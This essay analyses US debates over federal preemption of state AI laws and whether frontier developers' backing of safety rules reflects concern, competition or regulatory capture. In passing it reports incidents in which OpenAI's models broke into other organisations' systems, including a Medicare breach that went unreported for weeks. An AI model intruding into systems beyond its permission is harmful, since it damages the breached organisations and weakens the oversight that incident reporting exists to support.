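The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to override state AI laws. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

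None of these steps repealed a state law, but pressure can still lead a state to change one. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

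As introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary under which the Act would instead set a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws.

If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and made that rule a ceiling, it would displace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. As a floor, the federal rule would leave those deadlines in place, and another state could require reports within 24 hours.

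The industry objects that a floor leaves companies with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the goal should be "a harmonized national approach" and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. For frontier safety the problem is still small, because California, New York and Illinois ask for much the same documents, but it would grow if states diverged. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal that would override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". The incidents of 2026 support his point, since by August OpenAI found its own June proposal too narrow.

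Political conditions now favour a mandatory minimum standard. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan may pursue legislation without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of these companies often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reported. They argue that a large company can afford lawyers, auditors and monitoring systems, so it gains from a law that makes everyone buy them.

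OpenAI's request for more regulation from California prompted the same suspicion. The company said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said that similar requirements could become a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to more companies, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

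The usual reply to the concern that binding rules stifle competition is that small companies are exempt. SB 53's main duties fall only on large developers, and legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet objections. Amodei told KQED that he liked this distinction because Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier.

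This answers most of the objection for startups, but less of it for a company about to cross the threshold. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.03% for one with $30 billion. Monitoring is a partial exception, because its cost rises with the amount of computing a developer does, so the biggest developers would pay the most. Kimura's warning is also about the future, since an exemption protects small companies only while legislators keep it, and every dangerous model from a small developer will be an argument for lowering the threshold.

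Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that safety laws reliably protect large companies. Both have more money and lawyers than almost any competitor, so if the theory were right, they should have welcomed the bill. A particular company may still expect to gain from a particular rule.

### Concern, competition or a weaker law

A company may support a law because it fears the risks, because the law would burden its rivals more, or because it wants to forestall a stricter one, and it may have all these motives at once. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary measures forestall stricter laws in much the same way.

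Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits the first two motives about equally well. A company that already does what a bill requires can back it out of conviction or to impose the cost of compliance on competitors. Anthropic spoke of "a level playing field". Support for a duty the company doesn't yet meet would be better evidence of concern about risk.

By that standard, Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases counts for more than its endorsement of SB 53, because officials could use the power against Anthropic's own products. The risk was real, since Anthropic published the proposal in the same month that the government cut off foreign access to two of its models. But the proposal is still the company's own plan, with safeguards it chose. It would be more convincing if Anthropic backed a specific bill that contained such a power along with parts the company disliked.

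OpenAI's record is more mixed:

- It had already begun the monitoring it wants California to require, so a law would mainly bring competitors up to its level.
- Its support for audits in Illinois was more costly, because the law gives an outsider access to unredacted documents and requires a public summary.
- It wants developers to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's systems. Lehane repeated this on 9 September, 28 days after OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach and a day before it told Services Australia.

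The last item is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is also a duty the company wasn't meeting. The duty would bind OpenAI even if Lehane was, as a cynic could say, preparing for the bad news to come out.

Timing is the best evidence that a company wants to shape or avoid a stricter law. OpenAI praised SB 53 after legislators had removed the audits and cut the penalties, and it supported RAISE after Hochul had brought it into line with California's law. Until July 2026, this motive explains OpenAI's conduct better than the others do, because the company repeatedly paired its support with a request for uniformity or a warning against going further. Its later positions are harder to explain this way, but it took them after the Hugging Face breach, when it was facing investigations and had strong reasons to look responsible. This soon after the breach, it is hard to tell a real change of mind from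 a response to pressure.

Political spending could help show whether companies mean what they say about regulation. Meta called SB 53 a positive step but has since spent tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favour AI regulation, which makes it hard to accept the praise as sincere. Lobbying filings are of limited use because they can show that Alphabet and Meta spent money on a bill without showing which changes they asked for. Publishing the amendments that each company requests would settle many of the arguments about which rules they support.

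The rewritten FRONTIER Act is a clearer test of whether OpenAI supports binding rules. In July Lehane called many provisions of an earlier draft "thoughtful and worthy of support", and in September he wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes no AI developer among the supporters, but legislators choose whom to quote. The November version keeps audits and expands incident reporting but drops the single national standard that OpenAI has sought since 2024. If OpenAI supports this version, it will be accepting a binding law without the benefit it has requested most consistently.
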